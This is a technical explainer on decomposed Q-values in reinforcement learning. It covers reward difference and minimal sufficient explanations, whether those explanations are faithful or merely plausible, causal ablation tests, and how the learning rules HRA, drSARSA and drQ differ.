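# Do decomposed Q-values explain why a reinforcement-learning policy acts, or only what it expects to earn?

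## What are decomposed Q-values, and how are they used to explain an action?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state (for a delivery robot, perhaps its position, its battery charge and the people nearby) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which maps each state to one action or to probabilities over several. In modern systems the policy usually depends on a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the subfield that tries to explain these choices, and decomposed Q-values are one of its tools.

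The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present onward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>k</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The agent therefore has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

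The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action in the current state and then following a given policy. Because it depends on what the agent does afterwards, turning into an alley has a lower Q-value for a robot that drives badly in alleys than for one that drives well. An agent that has a Q-value for every available action can act greedily by taking the action with the highest one. Other systems use two networks. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the value of what the actor does. Training improves the critic's estimates and shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated values.

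### Splitting the value by reward component

The reward is very often a sum that a human designer wrote term by term. Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent must set a spacecraft down on a pad, is typical. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists nine reward components for it. Four are a reward for landing and separate penalties for crashing, using the main engine and using the side engines. The other five are shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns. There is one for staying upright, one for moving toward the pad, one for low velocity, and one for each of the two legs touching the ground.

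An ordinary agent receives only the sum of these terms, so it learns one Q-value per action, and that number mixes fuel with crashes. With reward decomposition, the agent receives each term separately and learns one Q-value per action for each term.

Why the pieces add up again takes one line to show. Let the reward be a sum of components, $R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)$, and fix any policy π. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a),$$

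where every expectation starts with action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. The middle step only changes the order of addition, which is legitimate because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent of each other. Each $Q_c^{\pi}$ is a component value. Their sum, the composite value, is the ordinary Q-value.

Each reward component can be any function of state and action, such as one that gives minus 100 on a crash and zero otherwise, but the total reward must be a linear combination of the components. MacGlashan and colleagues prove a version with weights, in which the reward is $\sum_i w_i R_i$ and the Q-value is $\sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}$. For a fixed policy, the component values don't depend on the weights, so a designer can compute the policy's value under different weights without relearning anything. A reward that multiplies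 speed by safety, or takes the smaller of the two, does not split into speed and safety components this way.

The algebra uses the same policy π in every term. If the speed value assumed a robot that drives only for speed, and the safety value assumed one that drives only for safety, their sum would not describe any robot. Some learning rules for component values make this mistake. The derivation also assumes nothing about how π picks its actions, so the Q-values split into components whether the policy is greedy, random or hand-written.

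### Reward differences

A component value on its own explains little. That the short route has a speed value of 12 means nothing until there is another route to compare it with. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, therefore proposed to explain a choice by contrast, as an answer to why the agent took one action and not some particular other one. Their setting was a style of programming in which the programmer leaves certain decisions open and reinforcement learning fills them in. For two actions they subtract one list of component values from the other:

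$$\Delta(s,a_1,a_2)=\vec{Q}(s,a_1)-\vec{Q}(s,a_2).$$

This list is the reward difference explanation, or RDX. An entry is positive if $a_1$ has the higher value for that component and negative if $a_2$ does. The entries sum to the difference between the two composite values, so when a greedy agent takes $a_1$ over $a_2$, the positive entries add up to more than the negative ones in absolute value, unless the composite values are tied.

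Their demonstration uses a grid where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit while lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others. A strike ends the game. They gave each fruit location its own reward type and added one for lightning, making nine types in all. In one state the learned Q-values favoured moving right, but it was impossible to tell from those values alone whether the agent was after a particular fruit or avoiding a storm. The RDX for right against left had one large positive entry, for a single fruit worth 0.14 more if the agent went right. Losses in other components totalled about 0.12.

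*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019), from largely the same group at Oregon State University, extended the idea from adaptive programs to reinforcement-learning agents in general. Its opening example is a car that swerves in a racing game. The Q-value alone does not show whether the swerve brought the car closer to the goal or kept it from hitting something. The paper also contains a learning rule for component values and a proof about where it converges, but most later work took up the paper's definitions.

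An invented example will serve from here on. A delivery robot can take a short route, through a crowded yard, or a long one around it. Its reward is the sum of three components, for speed, battery and safety, and it has learned these component values:

| Component | Short route | Long route | RDX (short minus long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Battery | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Safety | −5 | −1 | −4 |
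| Composite value | 12 | 9 | +3 |

A greedy robot takes the short route because its total Q-value is 12, compared with 9 for the other route. The reward difference explanation (RDX) is +5 for speed, +2 for battery and −4 for safety, so the advantages of the short route exceed its drawback by 3.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX with three components is easy to read at a glance. With nine, or with the more than ten reward types that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention for an agent playing the video game Dota 2, it becomes a crowded bar chart. They therefore define a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which consists of two sets of components.

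The definition begins with the total disadvantage of the chosen action, which is the combined size of all the negative entries in the RDX:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|.$$

The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose advantages together exceed that total:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d.$$

If several sets of the same size qualify, MSX⁺ is the one with the largest sum. It can be found by sorting the positive entries from largest to smallest and adding them until the total passes *d*. For the robot, *d* is 4. Speed alone contributes 5, so MSX⁺ contains only speed and the explanation omits battery.

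The negative set answers a follow-up question: given these advantages, which drawbacks make every one of them necessary? To find it, Juozapaitis and colleagues first compute what they call the just-insufficient advantage, the sum of the entries in MSX⁺ without the smallest of them:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c.$$

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of components whose disadvantages together exceed *v*:

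$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v.$$

For the robot, MSX⁺ contains only speed, so removing its smallest member leaves nothing and *v* is 0. Any drawback exceeds 0, and safety is the only drawback, so MSX⁻ contains only safety. The explanation is that the robot took the short route because the gain in speed outweighs the loss of safety.

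The negative set matters more when the margin is smaller. Suppose the yard is busier and the safety value of the short route is −7 instead of −5. The composite values are now 10 and 9, so the robot still takes the short route, but the RDX is +5, +2, −6. Speed's advantage of 5 no longer outweighs the safety loss of 6, so the explanation must also include battery, even though neither of battery's values changed. Together their advantage is 7. The just-insufficient advantage is 7 − 2 = 5, which is less than the safety loss, so safety by itself shows why speed would not have been enough.

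The sets also depend on how the designer divided the reward into components. If the original robot's speed component had been split into two, each with an advantage of 2.5, no single entry would have exceeded 4 and the MSX would have needed both halves. The composite values and a greedy robot's choices would be the same. When the chosen action is better in every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are empty, meaning that the action dominates. Taken literally, their formula would still return one component, because the total disadvantage is 0 and the empty set's sum, also 0, is not greater than that. They plainly intend the verbal reading.

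Minimal sets of reasons predate reward decomposition. In 2009, Khan, Poupart and Black defined minimal sufficient explanations for planning problems in which the planner already has a complete model of the environment. Their explanations were long because each had to show that the recommended action beats every alternative at once, while assuming the worst about any term it left out. The MSX for decomposed Q-values is shorter because it compares only two actions and uses the drawbacks that the agent predicts. Erwig and colleagues computed the MSX for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy in the fruit-and-lightning grid, and a single reward type out of nine was enough in the great majority of cases. This suggests that the explanations can be easy to read, but the result comes from one small synthetic problem in which each fruit was its own reward type.

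Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the MSX as a certificate for the preference. Given the listed numbers, it does prove that the short route must have the higher composite value, but the certificate is only as reliable as the learned values it uses.

### How widely researchers use it

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the most recent large count, covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. It sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action) and by how they explain it. Among the methods for single actions, 54 works use feature importance (which parts of the state mattered to the choice) and 31 use expected outcomes. Ten of those 31 express the outcome as reward, and eight of the ten use reward decomposition. Reward decomposition is therefore close to standard among methods that explain an action by expected reward, but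 there are few such methods. One of the eight, by Iucci and colleagues (2021), resembles the invented robot example. It uses an RDX to compare two actions that concern the robot's speed across four reward types, in a task that a human and a robot share.

More papers have appeared since the survey's cutoff. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to decompose the reward function in place of the designer. The model receives the function's Python code, identifies the meaningful components and rewrites the code to return them separately. The system can also split a Q-value by time to show when the reward is expected to arrive. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes RDX and MSX in its survey of methods for wireless systems. MacGlashan and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, treat component values mainly as a debugging aid for people who build agents, a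 use that a count of explainability papers will largely miss.

### What "because of speed" could mean

These works disagree about what component values are, mostly without acknowledging it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call each entry of an RDX a reason for the preference. They concluded from explanations in Lunar Lander that shaping rewards governed their agents' decisions almost entirely, which is a causal claim. Saulières writes that to understand a choice "it is sufficient to look at the type of reward" the agent seeks to maximise, yet classifies the method under expected outcomes, as *TalkToAgent* also does. MacGlashan and colleagues use component values for insight into what the agent expects to happen, and introduce a separate measure of how much each component affects its decisions. In an earlier survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that users should not assume causal relationships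 where an explanation supplies only correlations. They were discussing a different family of methods, which model the environment, but the warning applies equally here.

The MSX produced the sentence "The robot took the short route because of speed," which a listener could reasonably understand in any of the following ways.

- The speed values entered the choice. The numbers 12 and 7 were among those the robot added up before it compared the totals. This is a claim about the mechanism, and a weak one, since it holds for battery and safety as well.
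- Without speed, the robot would have chosen otherwise. This is what most people mean by "because", and it is a claim about a situation that did not occur. It is also incomplete until somebody specifies what "without speed" involves. Deleting the speed values from the sum is one thing, and training a new robot that never received a reward for speed is another.
- The short route is expected to be faster. This is a forecast about the route and about how the robot will drive along it. It can be perfectly true of a robot that chose by tossing a coin.

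The RDX is +5, +2, −4 in all of these cases, and the coin-tossing robot's component values are as well defined as any other's. A dispatcher who wants to know when the parcel will arrive needs only the forecast, but a safety engineer who wants to know whether a larger penalty would keep the robot out of the yard needs to know what it would otherwise have done. The question is which of these claims a list of component values can support, and what must be true of the agent and the way it learned those values for "because of speed" to mean more than "it will probably be quick".

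## What would make such an explanation faithful?

"Because of speed" can answer three different questions about the robot, and each answer needs its own test.

One question is which quantities entered the computation that chose the trained robot's action. We can test this with decision-time ablation, in which we delete one component value from the sum, leave everything else the robot has learned unchanged, and see whether the action changes. Without speed, the short route totals 5 − 5 = 0 and the long route 3 − 1 = 2, so the robot takes the long one. Without battery, the totals are 7 and 6, and it still takes the short one. The influence measure that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced is also aimed at this question.

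Retraining ablation tests what a robot would do if it had never received a reward for speed. The experimenter trains a new robot without that reward component and compares its actions with the original's. The table of component values can't predict the result, because its values apply to the old robot's driving and the new one may drive differently all the way to the door. The experimenter also needs to train a fresh robot on all three components as a control, since two training runs can differ by chance alone.

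We can test the returns predicted for the short route by sending the robot down it many times and comparing the average return it collects in each component with the corresponding component value. This requires no ablation. A component value is accurate if it matches the average.

An explanation is faithful if changing the causes it names changes the action in the way it implies. This differs from accuracy, which is a property of forecasts. The explanation "because of speed" is faithful to the greedy robot under decision-time ablation, but nobody yet knows whether it would remain so after retraining.

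### Faithfulness and plausibility

The term "faithful" comes from research on explaining the decisions of language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which convince people. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations people have written. It learns to write convincing reasons, but those reasons need not reflect what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility in a way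 that doesn't require the model's decision to be correct.

Decomposed Q-values make very plausible explanations because the components have names the designer chose, the numbers add up to the total, and the conclusion sounds like something a person would say. The same is true of the robot that tosses a coin, even though deleting its speed values would not change what it does.

One practical rule Jacovi and Goldberg draw from the distinction is that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

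Another is that a user's improved performance is no evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers, marking random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with any answer. A study in which people predict or supervise an agent better when shown component values could therefore show that the display is useful without showing that it is faithful.

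The remaining rule concerns models that supposedly explain themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg regard such "inherent interpretability" as a claim to verify with the same tests as any other. By this rule, an agent that computes component values and adds them up still needs testing, even though the explanation is part of its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give attention as a cautionary example. Attention is a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

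How to run the verification is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions, which authors seldom stated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently of each other.

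The third underlies erasure tests. The experimenter removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most relevant and expects the decision to change, or removes the least relevant parts and expects it to stay the same. Decision-time ablation applies this test to the agent's sum instead of its input. Independence holds for the sum by construction, because deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. But whether a missing 5 points changes the choice depends on how large the other differences are, so the terms don't affect the choice independently.

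Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it summarises, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input where it fails. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input. That suits decomposed Q-values, because an RDX belongs to a single state and could be much more faithful in the yard than on the open road. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that researchers still rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

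### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things an explanation of a reinforcement-learning agent can be about: behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from its actions, chiefly the return it collects) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes, made by the agent or by an observer). The paper explains each in terms of state features, the individual pieces of information the agent observes, but the same distinction applies to explanations in terms of reward components.

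Their example is an autonomous car that navigates by road signs. At each junction, a sign shows the direction and distance to the destination. The car follows the direction and ignores the distance. At the first junction, the sign points right, with 10 miles to go, and the car turns right. A left turn would have led to the destination by a route of equal length.

The direction on that first sign explains why the car turned right, because the car would not reliably have done so without it. It does not explain the outcome, because both turns lead to the same return. The distance does not affect the car's behaviour, but an observer who reads "10 miles" can estimate how long the rest of the trip will take.

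Beechey and colleagues give a numerical example in which information about direction determines a car's action at two junctions but affects its expected return at only one. Each action has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination adds 10, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. If the direction is missing at the first junction, the car picks a side at random and still gets 8. At the second, a left turn reaches the destination and a right turn leaves the map, so without the direction the car goes wrong half the time and its expected return drops from 9 to 4.

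The example also challenges the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because identical choices on ordinary inputs don't establish identical reasoning. Beechey and colleagues compare two versions of the car. Version A uses only the direction. Version B can use either the direction or the distance, and turns right if it sees an arrow to the right or the number 10. The two cars make identical turns when the signs are intact, so the difference appears only when somebody intervenes. With the arrow at the first junction covered, A chooses at random while B still turns right.

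Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier studies using Shapley values conflate the three targets or leave unclear which one they explain. Shapley values divide a result among contributors by averaging each one's marginal effect over every order in which the contributors could join. They raise further problems when the contributors are correlated. Several of these studies analysed an agent's value function, and Beechey and colleagues warn against treating the results as explanations of behaviour.

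They show why with a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is 0 from every position. In the position they examine, the agent must block the opponent from completing a line. An explanation of the predicted return gives every square a contribution of zero, which is correct, because no square helps to predict a result that never varies. Anyone who read it as an explanation of behaviour would conclude that the opponent's two marks had no bearing on the agent's move, even though those marks matter most in the explanation of outcomes.

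A component value is a prediction of return, and if it is accurate it also describes an outcome. It explains behaviour only if the policy uses it, or something equivalent to it, to choose actions. In the car example, the prediction doesn't explain behaviour at all, because the car never uses the distance. In a greedy agent, the predictions are the inputs to the choice, so they also help explain it. This makes prediction and explanation easy to confuse with decomposed Q-values, and it is why reading the values as explanations of behaviour isn't simply a mistake.

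To find out how an agent would act without some of its information, one could train a new agent that lacks it. Beechey and colleagues also reject this approach for their purposes, because training may fail to converge, and even if it succeeds, the new policy solves a different optimisation problem and may not match what the original agent would have done. The original agent might have been far from optimal, or might not have learned from rewards at all. The same objection applies to retraining without one of the reward components. Retraining is a poor way to learn about the computation inside the existing agent, but it is the right way to learn what a change to the reward would produce, which designers often want to know.

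### A case where the two ablations disagree

The choice of test can matter because a component can pass one ablation and fail the other, as an invented example with two decisions shows. The reward has two components. Action R ends the episode at once. Action L gives no immediate reward but leads to a choice between x and y, either of which ends the episode. There is no discounting.

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
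|---|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| L, then y | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The full agent takes L and then x, for a total of 10. Its component values at the first decision are (0, 10) for L and (5, 4) for R, so the RDX is (−5, +6). According to the MSX, the agent took L because component 2 outweighs component 1.

Now remove component 2 in each of the two ways.

| Agent | Value of L | Value of R | What it does |
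|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 10 | 9 | L, then x |
| Component 2 deleted at decision time | 0 | 5 | R |
| Retrained without component 2 | 6 | 5 | L, then y |

Ablating component 2 at decision time makes the agent switch to R, which confirms the explanation. Retraining contradicts it, because an agent trained only on component 1 still takes L and differs from the original only at the next decision, where it picks y. A designer who read the MSX and dropped component 2 from the reward to stop the agent taking L would therefore find that the retrained agent still takes it.

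The two tests give different values for L in component 1. The full agent's value is 0, which is accurate because that agent later chooses x and collects nothing in component 1. But it chooses x only because of the 10 points in component 2. Deleting component 2 from the sum at the first decision removes those points but still assumes that the agent will later choose x. The retrained agent has no reason to choose x, so it chooses y, and L is worth 6 to that agent.

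The ablated agent takes R because L looks worthless to it. But if it were placed after L, with component 2 still deleted, it would choose y and collect 6, so its estimate of L does not reflect how it would act afterwards.

In this example, retraining amounts to continuing decision-time ablation, with values re-estimated after each greedy step, until the policy stops changing. Reinforcement learning methods commonly alternate between estimating the current policy's values and making the policy greedy with respect to those estimates. Decision-time ablation performs only one greedy step, using the old policy's component-1 values. The resulting policy takes R at the start and would take y after L. Under this policy, L is worth 6, so a second greedy step produces a policy that takes L, then y, as the retrained agent does.

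The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, so neither is simply a more cautious version of the other. If the reward for x drops from 10 to 8 and everything else stays the same, the full agent takes R, which is worth 9 against 8 for L. Deleting component 2 at decision time leaves R ahead, 5 to 0, so the component looks irrelevant to the choice. But an agent retrained without component 2 takes L and then y, which is worth 6 against 5 for R.

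The gap between the two ablations depends on the agent having a later choice to make. If every action ended the episode, each component value would be the immediate reward in that component, the same for every policy, and the two ablations would agree (assuming the retrained agent learns its values correctly). Baier, Keane and colleagues make the general point in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that don't occur with a single one, and this gap is an example.

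Research on causal models of games formalizes the same distinction. *Discovering Agents* (2022) separates pre-policy interventions, which happen before agents select their policies and so allow them to adapt, from post-policy interventions, which happen too late for them to adapt. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) handles both in one model by letting an intervention act either on ordinary variables or on the mechanisms through which agents arrive at their decision rules. Retraining without a component is a pre-policy intervention, while ablating it at decision time resembles a post-policy one in that the rest of the agent can't adapt.

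The resemblance is limited. If a designer stopped giving the reward for component 2 after training, the agent would still take L and x, because the agent itself would be unchanged, and it would collect 0. Decision-time ablation instead changes the agent's calculation. "Without component 2" can therefore mean at least three different changes, and in this example they lead to three different results.

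### Planning as a causal model

If the problem is that values depend on later choices, one remedy is to include those choices in the causal model. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment. It uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. To intervene, one sets a variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it.

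Some variables form the context, which stays fixed and never counts as a cause. Here that is the discount factor γ. The possible causes are the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the values of states. The model also has a true-or-false variable for each state and action, recording whether the policy takes that action there. The equations are those of planning itself. The central one gives the value of a state:

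$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

*T* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *R* is the reward for that transition. The Bellman optimality equation defines the value of a state as the value of its best action, which is the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. Another equation defines the policy as taking that best action.

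The thing to explain is a contrast, such as "the agent takes L" being true and "the agent takes R" being false. Nashed and colleagues take their definition of a cause from the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of variables *X* is a weak cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

- The event happened, and *X* had the values it had.
- Some other values of *X*, possibly combined with changes to a further set of variables *W*, would have prevented the event.
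- With *X* at its actual values, the event still happens, even with some or all of the changes to *W* in place.

An actual cause is a weak cause with no unnecessary parts. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |*W*|), where *W* is the set of other variables that must change for the cause to make a difference. A cause that makes the difference by itself has responsibility 1, and one that needs a change in one other variable has responsibility 1/2.

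The definition is more discriminating than either ablation in the two-step example. Component 2 gives a single reward of 10 for x. If that reward were 0, the value of the state after L would fall to 6, below the 9 for R, and the agent would take R. The reward is therefore an actual cause of the choice of L, with responsibility 1.

The result is different for component 2 as a whole. Nashed and colleagues allow rewards that follow a common rule to vary together, so a single switch can represent the component. Turning it off removes both the 10 for x and the 4 for R, so the agent compares 6 with 5 and still takes L. But if the reward for y were 0 instead of 6, the agent would take L with the switch on (10 against 9) and R with it off (0 against 5). Component 2 is therefore an actual cause of L, with responsibility 1/2, because the reward for y would otherwise still make L the better choice when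 component 2 is off.

The max in the value equation lets the later choice adjust. Component values have no max of their own because they come from policy evaluation, which estimates the returns of a fixed policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), an earlier version of the work, notes that its causal graph reproduces either planning or policy evaluation, depending on whether it keeps a separate value for each action. The 2025 paper adds that without the max, the graph no longer yields counterfactual scenarios consistent with the original problem.

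They also consider intervening directly on the values of future states, which is attractive because a value summarises much reward and transition information in one number. They object that a value set by hand no longer follows from the rewards, so the values become inconsistent with the Bellman equation. They accept the result as approximate and switch to a heuristic search for influential states. Decision-time ablation has the same defect when used to explain what a planner would do under a different reward. In the example, it leaves L worth 0 to an agent that could get 6 from it.

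Nashed and colleagues class the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues as a heuristic, one that draws on counterfactual reasoning without a formal causal analysis. That seems right as a description of how the MSX came about. Nashed and colleagues' own guarantee relies on an exact method that works for problems with a finite horizon and requires rewards and probabilities to take a limited set of values. The computation it needs also grows quickly, so most of their experiments use an approximate algorithm.

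More important for decomposed Q-values, the theorem is about an agent that selects its actions by solving these equations. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no explicit table of transition probabilities to intervene on, as the paper acknowledges, and at decision time it uses values it learned earlier instead of replanning. For such an agent, the planning model describes what an ideal planner would do if the reward changed, which is close to the retraining question. It doesn't describe the computation that chose the action. Despite its inconsistency, decision-time ablation tests that computation more directly.

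### Intervening on a trained policy

An alternative that needs no model of the agent's reasoning is to disturb a trained policy's actions and record what happens. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) run many episodes, adding a small random shift to every action the policy selects before the environment receives it, and record each episode's total reward. Because the shifts are random, a systematic link between them and the reward is evidence of causation.

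An episode may contain thousands of states and actions, so Kekić and colleagues compress it into a causal model with two variables. The target, *Y*, is the total reward, and its single cause, *Z*, is a learned function of the states and actions. Shifting the actions in the real system and then summarising the episode should give the same distribution as summarising the shifts first and applying them to the small model. They call this interventional consistency, and training minimises the departure from it. They prove that for a certain class of systems, if a perfectly consistent summary exists, it is unique up to scale and an added constant. Without this uniqueness, two equally good summaries could explain the same policy by different causes. They report that the method uncovered behavioural patterns and biases in policies for balancing a pendulum and for robot table tennis.

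For the delivery robot, a researcher would nudge the steering and throttle on many trips to find which features of the driving raise or lower the total reward. They might find that late braking at the yard gate accounts for most of the lost reward. Unlike an RDX, this would be a causal claim based on an intervention. But in Beechey and colleagues' terms, it explains an outcome. The intervention happens after the policy has selected an action, so it can show how much reward late braking loses but not why the policy brakes late. The target can be any single number computed from the rewards, so the researcher could also find out what affects the return in one component, such as safety. That would still not explain why the policy acts, because the procedure would work just as well on the robot that picks its route by tossing a coin.

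## Do component values predict what the policy will actually earn?

Accurate component values exist for any policy, but the agent has to estimate them from experience, and the estimates depend on the learning rule. Researchers have used three main rules, which can give different estimates for the same action in the same state.

### Three learning rules

In the simplest setting, which researchers call tabular, the agent stores a separate number for every combination of state, action and component. Suppose it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives the reward $r_c$ in component *c* and arrives in state *s′*. It then moves the stored number part of the way toward a target:

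$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The agent takes that value from its own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The value depends on the next action, *a′*, and the three rules differ only in their choice of *a′*.

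| Rule | Next action *a′* in the target | What the component values converge to |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component *c* alone | The most that any policy could earn in *c* |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes next | What the training policy earns in *c*, random exploratory moves included |
| drQ | The best action for the sum of all components | What the optimal policy for the whole reward earns in *c* |

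Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to speed up learning, not to explain actions. They reasoned that very different sets of values can lead a greedy agent to the same actions, so the values can be wrong if they are easy to learn. A value that depends on a single fruit is much easier to learn than one that depends on every fruit in the maze. Their agent beat human performance at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They also state that the sum of HRA's component values differs from the true optimal values, and that acting on it generally doesn't produce an optimal policy.

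The idea behind drSARSA appeared earlier in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). Each reward component has its own subagent, which sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator that takes the action with the highest sum. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent learns with Sarsa, which updates from the action actually taken next, but its behaviour is suboptimal if every subagent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward, as in HRA.

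Juozapaitis and colleagues object to drSARSA for a different reason. Its values reflect the random actions an agent takes while it learns, but people usually switch the randomness off afterwards. A delivery robot that swerves at random one time in ten will have more accidents in the crowded yard than it will after training, so its safety value for the short route will be too low. Less exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an RDX also needs good estimates for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent gets those only by trying them.

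Their own rule, drQ, first finds the action with the highest total Q-value across components, then uses that action in every component's target. They took the update from a method Kok and Vlassis published in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents, and treated each reward component as an agent.

### A return that no policy can collect

The two-step example shows the difference if action R pays more. As before, action L leads to a choice between x, which pays (0, 10) in the two components, and y, which pays (6, 0). Let R now pay (7, 6), a total of 13. The best an agent can do after L is 10, so it should take R. The three rules give these values for L:

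| Rule | L, component 1 | L, component 2 | L, total | First action | Return collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 6 | 10 | 16 | L | 10 |
| drSARSA, one action in ten random | 0.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 | R | 13 |
| drQ | 0 | 10 | 10 | R | 13 |

HRA's value of 16 is the sum of 6 points that require y and 10 points that require x. The agent can take only one of x and y, so no policy collects 16. Because 16 is greater than 13, the agent takes L, then x, and ends up with 10.

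HRA's explanation is also wrong. Its RDX for L over R is (−1, +4), which would mean that the agent gives up 1 point in component 1 to gain 4 in component 2, but it actually gives up 7 points to gain 4.

The drSARSA values are slightly off because the training policy takes y one time in twenty (a random move picks y half the time). The error is harmless here, but it would grow if the random move led to a large penalty, such as for stepping off a cliff.

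### Attractors

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, explained why HRA's rule goes wrong and found that it can stop an agent from doing anything at all. The correct equation for an optimal value sums the component values for each next action, then takes the maximum over actions. HRA's rule takes the maximum for each component separately, then sums the results. Its total is too high unless some next action is best for every component at once. If that is always the case, HRA is accurate, but there are no trade-offs for an RDX to explain.

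The simplest case has one state and three actions. Two of the actions end the episode, one collecting a reward $r_1$ and the other a reward $r_2$, and the third does nothing. Under HRA's rule, the value of doing nothing is $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$, because each component's value is computed as if the agent will collect that component's reward on the next step. With both rewards at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1.8 and collecting either reward is worth 1. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it waits forever and earns 0 instead of the expected 1.8.

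Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but point out that a tie isn't the cause. With rewards of 1 and 1.5, waiting still has the highest value, 2.25. Adding randomness to the system doesn't help either.

Such a state is called an attractor. A state is an attractor if the highest summed value of any action there is less than γ times the sum of each component's own best value. Attractors occur easily in navigation. For example, an agent might be next to a wall with three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. Moving toward one fruit takes the agent away from the other two, so that move has a summed value of γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall keeps all three fruits two steps away, for a summed value of 3γ². This is higher for any γ between 0.5 and 1, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

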